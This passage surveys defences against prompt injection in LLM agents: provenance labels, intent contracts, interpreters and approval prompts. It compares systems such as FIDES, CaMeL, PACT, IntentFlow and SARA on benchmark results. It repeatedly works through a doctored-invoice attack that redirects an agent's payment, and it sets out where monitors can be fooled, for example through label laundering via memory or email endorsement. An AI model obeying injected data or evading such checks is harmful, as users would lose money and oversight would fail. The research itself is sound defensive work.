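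Because the graph is unreliable, Agent-Sentry treats it as statistical evidence rather than applying a fixed rule to it. A classifier scores each call on 17 features, such as the share of arguments from each kind of source and how far a value has travelled through untrusted retrievals before reaching the call. Agent-Sentry checks unclear cases against a list of values seen in earlier harmless runs, and then uses a language model to compare the call with the request.

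On Sequeira and colleagues' own collection of recorded runs, the system blocked 96.8% of successful attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. When they trained it on that collection and tested it on runs from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. One reason was that many of the benchmark tasks take the account number or recipient entirely from a document, as the invoice example does, and to the classifier this resembles an injection. Sequeira and colleagues also say that the final model check won't reliably catch the attack in that example, a fake invoice that looks like a real one but has a different account number.

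### Passing names instead of values

FIDES avoids guessing by controlling what the planning model reads. Before a tool result enters the conversation, the software checks each field. Fields at least as trusted as the conversation stay visible. The software stores any less trusted field in memory under a new variable name and replaces it with that name, so the conversation keeps its trusted label.

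For the invoice, the steps might be:

1. `read_emails(...)` returns the email with its body replaced by the name `#read_emails_0.body`.
2. `query_llm("Find the account number", #read_emails_0.body)` sends the body to a quarantined model, and the answer goes into `#query_llm_0`.
3. `pay(account = #query_llm_0, ...)` is the planner's proposed call. The software looks up the name and finds both the number and its label, which is untrusted.

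A contract can therefore treat the untrusted account separately from the trusted decision to pay. In the summary example, the boss's address is trusted because the planner itself writes it, using a trusted conversation.

The quarantined model's answer inherits the labels of everything the model was given, so paraphrasing, reformatting or summarising a document doesn't remove its labels. This rule is conservative, because when the model reads a trusted and an untrusted document together, its answer is labelled untrusted even if every word came from the trusted one.

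Some tasks can't be planned without seeing some of the data, though. For example, a user might ask the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The planner's next step then depends on whether there is a request. FIDES has an `inspect` tool that reveals a variable's contents to the planner, but revealing an email puts untrusted text into the conversation and lowers the conversation's label for all later steps. The planner can instead have the quarantined model answer yes or no and inspect only the answer.

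A yes-or-no answer is safer than free text because even an attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can only choose between two next steps, both of which the planner writes. Free text would let him give the planner an instruction or a new address. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits: one bit for yes or no, about 1.6 for three options, and about 103 for a string of 20 lowercase letters and digits, which is more than enough for an account number.

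When FIDES combines two Boolean answers, the resulting label still has the type Boolean, so it doesn't show how many answers the planner has read, even though ten answers can carry ten bits. This small gap matters only if the planner asks a long series of questions about the same untrusted text, and limiting the number of questions would close it.

### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with the basic planner and with a version that stores results in variables but has no way to read them. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks each completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The last column is a plain average of the four environments.

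| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Variables only, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

No genuine injection succeeded against any planner with checks. Without checks, the basic planner let through 152 injections and FIDES let through 21. The checks therefore account for the absence of successful injections, and the variables recover some of the utility lost to the checks. With GPT-4o, the gain over the basic planner was modest, about eight percentage points on average. The row for variables alone also somewhat overstates that planner's utility, since it completed some tasks by guessing at information it couldn't read.

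With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic planner doubled to 16 points, and its score in Travel rose from 41% to 68%. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Even with better models, FIDES would stop agents from completing some tasks. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks by hand and found that in about 43% of the Banking and Slack tasks, the right next action depends on what a tool returns. A typical Banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES lets the agent read the file but blocks the resulting payment, as its policy requires.

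Fan and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo in 2026 with five models. It completed 20% to 60% of the harmless tasks, about as many as an undefended agent, but was no more secure with any of the models. This contradicts the 2025 result so completely that the two teams must have tested different things, most likely different policies. The 2026 figures shouldn't count as a fair test of what FIDES can do.

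### CaMeL's program and interpreter

CaMeL also keeps untrusted values away from the planner, but it plans the whole task at once. According to Girrens and Wang, a privileged model turns the user's request into executable code before any tool runs. A quarantined model interprets untrusted results during execution and can't change the code. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
email = find_email("Acme invoice")
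account = extract(email, "account number")
pay(account, ...)
```

The custom interpreter described earlier runs this program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Girrens and Wang call this label a capability. Each tool has its own policy for checking capabilities. Girrens and Wang point out that these policies can express conditions that a simple ordering of trust levels can't, but that security then depends on somebody writing every policy correctly.

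CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in when the planner runs. FIDES calls its planner again after each tool result, so the planner can respond to trusted fields or to an answer it has inspected. CaMeL's privileged model never sees a value produced during execution, so it has to write any branches into the program beforehand.

This seems to prevent agents from completing many harmless tasks. When Sequeira and colleagues ran CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 99.3% of attacks, completed 31.0% of harmless tasks and took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as Agent-Sentry. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it blocked every attack and completed between 11% and 31% of harmless tasks, depending on the model. The two separate tests both found low completion rates, although the figures may understate what CaMeL can do, because both teams were promoting a competing system and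 neither used one of the strongest models available in 2026.

For a payment tool, labels carried by the interpreter look clearly better than inferred ones. An interpreter can have bugs, but it records whether an account number in a proposed call came from the user or from a stranger, which inference can only guess. Inference makes more sense when a team has to protect an agent it can't rebuild, and then only if every authority-bearing argument defaults to low trust.

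### Masking what a call doesn't need

RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop but hides parts of the conversation before each step. It divides the conversation into labelled regions, and a screener selects the ones needed for the next step. RTBAS combines the labels of the selected regions and masks every region whose label is more restrictive than the combined label. The model then proposes a tool call. If the tool's policy doesn't allow the combined label, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call.

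Suppose a user has the agent look up a recipe online and then asks it to send Bob $20. The screener should find the recipe page irrelevant to the payment. RTBAS masks the page, the model proposes the payment from trusted text alone, and the call goes through. If the user asks the agent to buy the ingredients instead, the call depends on the page and the user has to approve it.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the tagged regions and lists the relevant ones. The other uses a small open model to measure how strongly an output depends on each region, and feeds these measurements to a neural network trained on 40 AgentDojo test cases. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

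That is hardly better than PACT's 77.4%, but the errors have different consequences. If PACT's resolver misses a source, the value gets a label it doesn't deserve. If RTBAS's screener misses a region with a more restrictive label, the model can't read that region and the agent may fail at its task. An attacker who gets the screener to mark his text as relevant lowers the label and triggers a request for confirmation. In both cases the label is still an upper bound on what the model could have read, so the screener's mistakes reduce utility and take up the user's attention but don't produce a false label.

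RTBAS has two limits that affect the running examples. First, it masks regions by label, not by relevance. With only two levels of trust, selecting one untrusted email also makes every other untrusted region visible, including the attacker's page. Giving each source its own label would help. Second, RTBAS compares one label with one policy for the whole call. In the summary example, the body depends on the page, so the recipient also counts as untrusted and the user has to confirm. A designer could avoid this by having the model generate each argument separately and masking the page while it writes the recipient.

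Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS prevented every attack on AgentDojo that violated its policies and lost less than 2% of utility. The utility figures of RTBAS and FIDES aren't directly comparable, because RTBAS can ask the user when FIDES would block.

### Labels for the fields of a tool result

Every method above needs starting labels for what the tools return. PACT assigns them mostly by tool, with EXTERNAL as the default for anything that reads emails, web pages or files. This is safe but crude, because one email contains fields that different parties control. FIDES can attach a label to any part of a structured result, and the label then covers everything below that part. A sensible labelling of an email in PACT's terms might be:

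| Field | Who determines it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Time received | The user's mail server | TOOL_OUTPUT |
| Message identifier in the mailbox | The user's mail system | TOOL_OUTPUT |
| Sender's address | The sender, subject to a server check | TOOL_OUTPUT if the check passes, otherwise EXTERNAL |
| Sender's display name | The sender | EXTERNAL |
| Subject and body | The sender | EXTERNAL |
| Attachments and their names | The sender | EXTERNAL |

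The check on the sender's address uses DMARC, a standard that lets a receiving server verify that a message comes from the domain it claims. Costa and colleagues mention it as a reason to trust the address more than the body. But DMARC shows only that the address is genuine, so an attacker can pass the check by writing from an address he chose on his own domain. A contract that accepts any verified sender as a recipient therefore lets the agent send messages to any stranger who has written to the user.

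Bank records have the same problem. The FIDES tests treated the amounts and dates of past transactions as trusted and their subject lines as untrusted. One task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading any untrusted field. The bank guarantees that the amount is accurate, but whoever sends the money chooses it, so an attacker could pick an amount to get a reaction.

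In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted everywhere if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. They used this rule instead of the DMARC idea to get a clear baseline. The rule is reasonable for comparing planners, but it relies on knowing where the attacks are. A real deployment has to label fields by who can write to them, including fields that nobody has attacked yet.

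### Combining two sources

When a program combines two values, PACT merges their labels by a fixed rule. With O for the set of contributing sources, τ for the trust level and B for the open obligations, the rule is

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

Take a payment reference made of a customer number and an invoice number. The user typed the customer number, 40217, and the invoice number, 88, comes from the email. Suppose values from email also carry an obligation that the user must confirm them. The two labels are

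- 40217: ⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩
- 88: ⟨{email}, EXTERNAL, {confirm}⟩

and the reference 40217-88 gets

⟨{user, email}, min(USER, EXTERNAL), ∅ ∪ {confirm}⟩ = ⟨{user, email}, EXTERNAL, {confirm}⟩.

A contract that requires USER for a payment reference blocks any reference that combines a customer number from the user with a number from another source. The customer number determines whose bill gets paid, but the label covers the whole string and doesn't record where each part came from. The designer can avoid this by giving the tool a separate argument for each number and having the tool join them after the check.

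Merging applies when both sources contributed to a value. If the user typed a full account number and the invoice contains the same one, merging would needlessly lower its trust to EXTERNAL, since the user's request was enough to determine it. Carried labels make this distinction easy because they record whether the program used the invoice, while a monitor that infers provenance can detect only that the strings match.

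### Keeping origins over several steps

The trust level in PACT can rise when a value passes through a tool. The merge rule never raises it, but after a call the monitor labels the result as the tool's contract specifies, whatever the trust of the inputs. Only the set of origins keeps the full history. Take the case mentioned earlier, in which a tool reformats text from a web page and another tool uses the result to configure a server:

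| Step | Origins | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the page | {web} | EXTERNAL |
| An internal tool reformats the text | {web, formatter} | TOOL_OUTPUT |
| The agent proposes to deploy the result | {web, formatter} | TOOL_OUTPUT |

If the deployment tool requires TOOL_OUTPUT, the value passes the trust test. The monitor blocks the call only because the contract forbids web origins and the value's origin set, {web, formatter}, includes web. A monitor that recorded only the latest step would have the set {formatter} and would allow the call.

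Fan and colleagues tested this by removing the accumulated origins in their controlled scenarios. Security fell from 100% to 80%, while utility stayed at 100%. The drop confirms that the forbidden-origin check catches attacks that the trust level misses. It doesn't measure how often such chains occur in real work, because the researchers built the scenarios to include them. With accumulation in place, PACT also stopped the attacks in 75 further tests on chains of 5, 10 and 20 steps.

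Whoever writes the contracts has to list forbidden origins for every argument that accepts TOOL_OUTPUT, because an empty list leaves the argument exposed. Recipients and accounts are safer by default because they require USER, but identifiers and configuration settings often have to accept TOOL_OUTPUT.

FIDES doesn't need the extra check because it gives a tool's result the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Text from the web therefore stays untrusted however many tools reformat it. RTBAS also passes the call's label to the result. A designer could do the same in PACT by setting the result's trust to the lowest of the contract's level and the inputs' levels.

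That stricter rule is less accurate in one useful case. Suppose the agent takes the name Acme from an email and looks it up in the register of payees. The accounts department entered the account number that comes back, and the email only determined which entry the tool returned. The stricter rule would label the number EXTERNAL, while PACT's rule more accurately labels it TOOL_OUTPUT and keeps the email among its origins. It seems best to make the stricter rule the default and exempt only tools that return values from a trusted store, since reformatting text doesn't make it more trustworthy.

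### Labels on stored memory

Labels also have to persist from one request to the next. In the invoice example, the user has the agent store the details on Monday and pay on Tuesday. If the agent saves the account number without its label and reads it back from its own notes, a monitor that treats those notes as trusted will classify the attacker's number as internal data.

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, stores each result as a description, the value itself and its security label. The planner receives only the description, perhaps "details of the Acme invoice", and might write a complete plan that retrieves the stored item and passes the account number to the payment tool. Before anything runs, a verifier follows the labels through the plan, finds that a low-integrity value would determine where the money goes, and rejects the plan. The planner can't try again, because Girrens and Wang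 don't want it to keep revising an unsafe plan until the verifier accepts one.

This works only if the descriptions are trustworthy. If the software copied the email's subject line into the description, the sender's words would reach Tuesday's planner. A description should come from the plan that created the item or from fixed text.

To test memory, Girrens and Wang turned AgentDojo tasks into sequences of requests where later requests use earlier results. With label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded on these sequences, and none succeeded on the original benchmark. When a later request needed a stored item, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time, compared with 95.4% without the checks. So the planner can usually find what it needs even when the contents are hidden from it.

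Utility fell much further, from 62.5% to 35.3% on the sequences and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original tasks. Girrens and Wang attribute this mainly to plans that pass outside data to tools requiring higher integrity. For this reason, SPA rejects payment of the genuine Acme invoice as well as the doctored one.

A separate memory also protects only the data that passes through it. An agent can store text by sending a message, editing a shared file or creating a calendar entry, and later read it back with an ordinary tool. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one tool may send private data and another returns sent messages labelled as public, so private data that the user sends to himself comes back without its restriction. An invoice can lose its untrusted label in the same way if the agent copies it into a file and the file tool labels the contents as internal. To prevent this, either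 the file tool has to keep the original label with the file, or the monitor has to treat everything the agent reads back as no more trusted than the least trusted text the agent could have written there.

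## When the origin of a value does not settle whether to use it

A correct label records where a value came from, but in two opposite cases the monitor needs more than that to decide whether the agent may use the value. In the first, a user asks the agent to write to "my manager", and the model picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trustworthy, but nobody asked for the legal team. In the second, the invoice case, the account number comes from an email that anyone could have written, but the agent needs an account number to pay.

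### A trusted value that nobody asked for

Ameur and colleagues call the legal team's address a trusted-but-unauthorized value, meaning one that comes from a trusted source but that the user did not ask for. Such values can come from an outdated directory, an old email thread or a document that an insider planted. Even without an attacker, the model may pick the wrong row and send the summary to the wrong people.

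A strict contract prevents this mistake. PACT's default requires USER for a recipient, while a directory lookup returns TOOL_OUTPUT, so the monitor blocks the legal team's address. It also blocks the manager's address, which comes from the same directory. To make "my manager" work, the designer has to lower the minimum to TOOL_OUTPUT. Every address in the directory then satisfies the contract, because trust levels distinguish the directory from a web page but not one row of the directory from another.

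IntentFlow adds a check on the value itself. From the user's request alone, it builds an intent contract, a list of what the user authorized. Unlike an argument contract, which belongs to a tool and stays the same for every task, an intent contract covers a single request. For "Send the Q3 summary to my manager" it might contain:

- action: send an email
- recipient: manager@company.com
- protected arguments: recipient, attachment

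A language model (GPT-4o-mini) drafts the contract. Fixed rules then parse dates, compare participant lists and drop fields that the chosen tool doesn't have. The manager's address comes from the alias directory, which has 15 entries and 77 phrases that refer to them.

An authority-bearing argument a with value v is safe only if both checks succeed:

IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) and ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

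Here I is the intent contract and P is the policy on sources. The first condition holds if v equals a value the contract authorizes for that argument or a closely related one, or if v appears word for word in the request. The legal team's address meets neither test, so the monitor stops the email even though the address comes from a trusted source. The earlier discussion of string matching covers the weakness of the word-for-word rule.

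IntentFlow gives each argument one of four outcomes, and the most restrictive one decides the whole call:

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Allow | The argument satisfies its checks |
| Sanitize | A policy rewrites a content value before the tool runs |
| Confirm | The monitor can't establish authorization and asks the user |
| Block | An authority-bearing value matches neither the contract nor the request, or a fixed rule forbids the call |

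A designer chooses how to treat unclear cases. If the alias directory doesn't contain "my manager", the strict configuration blocks the call, while the IF-Confirm configuration prompts the user.

The alias directory can also supply a trusted but unauthorized value. If the user got a new manager last week and nobody changed the entry, IntentFlow will authorize the old manager's address and reject the new one. A short list is easier to keep correct than a whole company directory, but someone still has to update it.

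### What the check on intent adds

In Ameur and colleagues' main benchmark of 200 attacks, provenance checks alone let 101 through (50.5%). IntentFlow with both checks and the SQL parser let 24 through (12.0%), all of which changed content arguments. It stopped all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments. The harmless counterparts of all 200 attacks ran, as did 46 of 50 harmless tasks that the researchers had made harder.

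The zero out of 134 is weaker evidence than it seems because the benchmark supplied the correct intent contract for every task, in addition to the injection labels and declared roles mentioned earlier. If the contract already contains the right recipient and the attack substitutes another, a test for equality will almost certainly catch the change. The result confirms that the monitor applies its rule correctly, but it does not show how often a contract drafted from a real request would be right.

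Ameur and colleagues replaced the supplied contracts with ones that GPT-4o-mini extracted, and none of the 400 decisions changed. They conclude that the benchmark's requests are too easy to test whether the extraction is accurate.

Provenance checks also add little when contracts are correct. A version that checked only intent stopped every attack on a recipient, participant, path or endpoint (the network address a query goes to). Provenance checks could account for at most 16 more blocks out of 200. Ameur and colleagues expect that share to grow when contracts contain errors, but they haven't measured it.

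Another of their tests gives a better reason to keep both checks. In 40 attacks, a trusted document contained a passage from outside, and the monitor labelled the whole document as trusted. The provenance check alone let all 40 through, while IntentFlow stopped them all. A check on intent can therefore stop an attack when outside text is wrongly labelled as trusted.

A separate set of 50 attacks used only values that were trusted but unauthorized: 15 wrong recipients, 10 each of wrong endpoints, file paths and participants, and five values that would have been right for a different request. Checking provenance alone let all 50 through because every value came from a trusted source. IntentFlow stopped all 50 attacks and completed all 50 harmless tasks. A simplified reimplementation of CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it rejected 16 harmless tasks that used an alias because it required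 each value to appear verbatim in the request. The comparison shows the benefit of an alias directory, but it doesn't test CaMeL itself, and Ameur and colleagues don't claim to rank the original systems.

Another test of IntentFlow used a live model, GPT-4o-mini, to propose the calls, again with correct contracts and injection labels supplied. The model proposed a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. Sixteen of the 17 came from attacks that put the instruction in one document and the value in another.

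### Authorizing a source instead of a value

An intent contract can't list a value that nobody knows yet, such as the flight code when someone asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which handles such tasks by authorizing sources.

Before the agent reads any outside data, a planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the expected calls and gives each security-critical argument one of four rules:

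| Permitted source | Check |
|---|---|
| The user's request | A language model compares the value with the request |
| Text copied from a named tool's results | String search, then a language model if the search fails |
| Something derived from a named tool's results | A language model judges |
| Any source | None |

AuthGraph then builds a second graph of what the agent did and compares it with the first. In Wang and colleagues' example, a compromised hotel listing contains a false flight code. Under the plan, flight codes may come only from the flight search. The checker looks for the code in the flight results, doesn't find it and blocks the booking. Trust levels alone would miss this attack, because hotel listings and flight results are both outside data.

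AuthGraph's rules also depend on the request, whereas PACT's contracts are fixed for each tool. If the user says a password is in a certain file, AuthGraph can permit that file as the source of the password, while PACT's default would reject it. But a language model writes AuthGraph's policy for every task, and if the policy omits a security-critical argument, the checker skips that argument without warning.

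With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph lowered the attack success rate from 40% to 1% and utility from 79% to 76%. Removing only the check on argument sources raised the attack success rate to 18%, so this check stops many attacks that the rest of AuthGraph misses.

However, the published prompt for the fallback check tells the model to reject a value only if it can quote a planted sentence from the permitted source that calls for that value. If the model followed this literally, it would accept the false flight code, because the genuine flight results contain no such sentence. Wang and colleagues report cases where the checker rejected untraceable values, but it would be safer to block any supposedly copied value that the string search can't find.

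AuthGraph and IntentFlow differ most clearly on the request to write to "my manager". If AuthGraph's plan names the company directory as the source of the recipient, AuthGraph accepts the legal team's address. Ameur and colleagues point out this possibility but didn't run AuthGraph, and nobody has tested whether its planner would write a narrower rule. IntentFlow rejects the legal team's address, but it would also reject a flight code the user had never seen if the code counted as authority-bearing.

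It seems best to authorize a value when the request determines it, and to authorize a source when only later data can supply the value. A designer can also authorize the result of one lookup, such as "the address in the directory entry for this user's manager". Enforcing that rule requires a record of which query returned which value. An interpreter that carries provenance labels can keep this record, but string matching can't reliably reconstruct it.

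### Separating what induces an action from what authorizes it

Outside text can supply an agent with data or propose an action, and a record of origins does not distinguish between the two. For example, an email address may appear in a signature, where it is only data, or in a request to forward a report to that address, which proposes both an action and its recipient. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) introduces SARA, a system that tracks this difference.

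SARA first turns the user's request into a list of permitted operations and their scope. A separate model, which doesn't see the rest of the conversation, then checks each tool result for text that proposes an action the available tools could perform. It doesn't judge whether the text is malicious. SARA keeps a record of each proposed action and its arguments for the rest of the task, and the agent can still read all of the text.

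After the first proposal, every call with outside effects must meet three conditions:

1. Its operation, target and scope fall within the user's request.
2. The objects it depends on come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
3. Every argument has support of its own, from the request, from those earlier results or from a harmless default.

Results from calls that skipped the full review can fill in details such as a file identifier, but they can't by themselves establish a new recipient or amount. Another rule keeps an untrusted value from gaining support just because the agent saved it and read it back. Suppose an email asks the agent to send a report to a stranger, and the agent saves the stranger's address in its contacts. A later lookup that returns the address doesn't count as support for using it, because the address first arrived in an outside proposal. The user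 can still authorize the address by putting it in the request.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, SARA reduced the attack success rate from 15.8% to 0.06%, while utility fell from 72.5% to 66.7%. Removing the record of outside proposals raised the attack success rate to 3.4%. Removing the condition on arguments raised it to 2.5%, so checking the arguments matters even when the call as a whole fits the user's goal. SARA offers no formal guarantee because language models make most of its judgements.

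The distinction doesn't solve the invoice problem, because bills normally propose an action. *Heads of Security* (2026) reprints the bill from AgentDojo's payment task, which includes a request to transfer the money to a stated account. The user's request gives only the file's name. A legitimate bill can therefore look like an outside command, and a forged bill may contain no instruction, only an account number. SARA's stated scope excludes attacks that work purely through data.

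### Why the two invoices look the same

Wang and colleagues explain why a check of sources can't tell a genuine invoice from a doctored one. Write π(t) for what such a monitor knows about a run t, namely the sequence of tools called and the kind of source that supplied each argument. If g is the run with the genuine invoice and d the run with the doctored one, then

π(g) = π(d).

In both runs, the agent reads an email and pays an account whose number comes from that email. Any rule that depends only on π must therefore make the same decision in both. The argument applies to any scheme that uses only labels, however accurate they are.

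Reading the invoice doesn't help much either. Agent-Sentry's instructions for its final model check use an electricity bill as an example of a payment to allow. Sequeira and colleagues give four reasons, all of which also apply to a competent forgery: the bill only describes a debt, it contains no commands to an AI, the payment matches the bill's details, and the user asked the agent to pay it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a user who tells an agent to act on a document has chosen to trust it, so an attack through that document isn't an authorization failure. They exclude these cases from their results. About 40% of tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark involve this kind of delegation, though only two attacks succeeded in a sample of 60 cases.

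It seems too hard on the user to treat "Pay the Acme invoice" as acceptance of any account number in an email that claims to come from Acme. The user has decided to pay Acme, and the account number is only a means of getting the money there. The monitor has to verify that the account belongs to Acme, and the invoice can't establish that, so the evidence has to come from another source.

### Four ways to handle the account number

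Suppose the agent receives a $980 invoice from Acme. Earlier payments went to an account ending in 4471, but the doctored invoice gives one ending in 9026. The table shows what happens under four policies, including in the case where Acme really has changed banks.

| Policy | Genuine invoice, usual account | Doctored invoice | Genuine invoice, new account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse numbers from documents | Not paid | Not paid | Not paid |
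| Match against registered payees | Paid | Held because the numbers differ | Held until someone updates the register |
| Verify through a second channel | Paid after a delay | Not paid if Acme denies the change | Paid after a delay |
| Ask the user | Paid if the user approves | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |

Refusal removes most of the convenience of having an agent. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, includes a version of refusal among its controls for this kind of invoice attack, letting the agent read invoices but not schedule payments. Refusal can also fail to stop the attack. A user who still has to pay the bill may open the email, copy the number and paste it into his request. The monitor then labels the attacker's number as USER and accepts it. A refusal should therefore come with a safer way to get the number.

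A payee register also requires trust in everyone who can edit it and in the step that matches the invoice to an entry. Paying the account on file protects the money, but it is better to compare that account with the one on the invoice first. A difference means either fraud or a real change of bank, and somebody should know about either before the payment goes out.

To verify through a second channel, someone calls Acme on a telephone number from the original contract or the company's own records. The number must not come from the invoice or a web search, since the attacker may control both, and a reply to the email isn't a second channel. A call takes staff time and may delay the payment by a day, so it makes sense mainly for new or changed accounts. It still relies on the stored contact details and the person who answers. If the user's bank compares the account holder's name with the payee's,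 that check takes less work but is weaker, because an attacker might open an account under a similar name.

Asking the user requires little new infrastructure but relies on what the user knows. If the prompt shows only the proposed number, he will probably compare it with the invoice, and the two will match because the agent took the number from the invoice. He needs to compare it with something the attacker didn't write.

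A company with regular suppliers should probably use a register for routine invoices and confirm any new or changed account through a second channel. A private user with a few monthly bills can use the record of past payments as the register, as long as one earlier fraudulent payment does not count as proof that an account is safe.

### A certificate limited to one role

The monitor also needs a way to accept an account number after a successful check without trusting the rest of the email. PACT's level L3 provides certificates for this purpose. A trusted procedure, such as a register lookup, issues a certificate

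d = (r, s, ρ, τᵐᵃˣ),

where r is the failed condition it excuses, s is the procedure, ρ is the set of argument roles for which it is valid, and τᵐᵃˣ is the highest trust level it can confer. Applying the certificate to a value v produces a value with the label

⟨O(v) ∪ {s}, min(τᵐᵃˣ, τ_cert(s)), B(v) \ {r}⟩.

As before, O(v) is the set of origins and B(v) is the set of open obligations. τ_cert(s) is the trust level assigned to the procedure. The certificate adds the procedure to the value's history and caps the new trust level. If r is an obligation, the certificate also closes r, and only r.

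Take the genuine account number ending in 4471. It arrives with the label ⟨{email}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ and fails the payment contract's requirement of USER. The register lists the number under Acme and issues

d = (trust ≥ USER, register, {target}, USER).

If the designer has assigned the register the level USER, the new label is

⟨{email, register}, min(USER, USER), ∅⟩ = ⟨{email, register}, USER, ∅⟩,

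and the account meets the requirement. The register has no entry for the number ending in 9026, so it issues no certificate and the monitor blocks the payment.

The earlier payment contract needs one change for this to work, because it also forbids emails as an origin of the account. A certificate waives only the condition it names and never removes an origin, so the genuine payment would still fail. The designer can drop the forbidden origins from the account entry, because the USER minimum still blocks uncertified account numbers from emails.

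Fan and colleagues prove that a valid certificate can't erase a value's origins, exceed its trust limit or apply to a role outside its scope. Their proof doesn't cover whether the procedure gave the right answer. A certificate from a careless user is as valid as one from a careful accounts department if the designer has assigned both the same trust.

The scope is also rather broad for payments. The target role covers accounts, recipients and file paths, and the formula does not tie a certificate to a particular payee or amount. If the user approved an account number for a $5 payment, the same certificate could allow its use in a $5,000 payment. A payment system should add the tool, payee, invoice, maximum amount and expiry date to the certificate.

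The benefit of certificates in ordinary work has not been measured. In the comparison of PACT's levels described earlier, utility had already reached 100% at L2, so L3 could not raise it.

### What a confirmation prompt has to show

A useful prompt for the doctored invoice would state the value, its source and how it differs from past payments:

> Pay $980.00 to the account ending in 9026?
>
> This account number comes from an email you received on Monday.
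>
> Your last 11 payments to Acme went to an account ending in 4471.

The last line matters most because it gives the user evidence from outside the email. The monitor should write all three lines from its labels and the payment records. If the model summarised the email's explanation for the new account, the attacker would in effect be writing part of the prompt. Kolluri and colleagues likewise recommend displaying labels and origins, which an attacker can't alter, but they leave the design of such prompts to future work.

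Many existing approval prompts show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that some products display "Allow this action?" without any context. The most common kind of prompt in deployed products shows a raw command on one line.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. The approval step contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do, and some reports fall into both groups. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't give the failure rate of prompts in general. They suggest that users respond to frequent, uninformative prompts by switching them off.

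On 30 harmless tasks with endpoints that were hard to resolve, IntentFlow's strict configuration completed 14 (46.7%). IntentFlow completed 28 (93.3%) when its monitor sent unresolved cases to a simulated user for confirmation. None of the 30 attacks succeeded in either configuration. The simulated user never made a mistake, so 93.3% is a best case.

The 50 attacks with trusted-but-unauthorized values show how much can depend on that assumption. The configuration with confirmation sent 40 of them to the user and counted all 40 as blocked. If a real user wrongly approved a fraction p of those prompts, the attack success rate would be

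(40 / 50) × p = 0.8p.

A user who made one mistake in ten would let 8% of the attacks through, and one who approved everything would let 80% through. These attacks are also hard to spot because the legal team's address is a real one at the user's own company.

After approval, the system must execute exactly the call that the user saw. IntentFlow computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, when it validates a call. It computes the hash again just before running the tool and stops if the two differ. This prevents anything from changing the account between the check and the payment. But the hash doesn't cover data that the arguments only point to. If the approved argument is a payee handle, someone could change the register entry it points to. The monitor should therefore look up the real account first, then show it to the user and include it in the hash.

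### Asking less often

Users will read approval prompts more carefully if they see fewer of them. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES to reduce the number of prompts. Prudentia shows the planning model which labels and policies apply, so that the model can look for a way to complete the task without approval. The software still determines when approval is necessary, so an injected document can't bypass it by manipulating the model.

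Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data once instead of approving each later call. Suppose a harmless email contains ten tasks that each require a consequential call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the agent reads the email as untrusted text, but if the user endorses the email first, the agent treats it as trusted and asks only once.

Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed in the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark. The average fell to 32.4 with basic label checks, 18.8 with FIDES and about 17 with Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia had a larger advantage over FIDES, needing 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8, but it completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

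No real users took part, so these counts rely on the assumption that people approve harmless calls and stop harmful ones. They also depend on which arguments the policies require to be trusted, and stricter policies would probably lead to more prompts.

Endorsement is dangerous for invoices because it applies to the whole email. A user who recognises Acme's invoice may endorse the email, which also makes the doctored account number trusted, so the agent doesn't ask about the account. Approving a plan such as "read the invoice and pay it" in advance has the same weakness, because neither the user nor the agent has seen the account number at that point.

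An "always allow" button is worse still if it covers the whole payment tool. It would be safer to let the user approve something narrower in advance, such as payments to Acme's registered account up to $1,000 a month. The monitor would then prompt the user only when the account changes or the total exceeds the limit. For a single email, the user could endorse the amount and due date, but the account would still need its own certificate.

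## How attackers obtain a false label or a false contract

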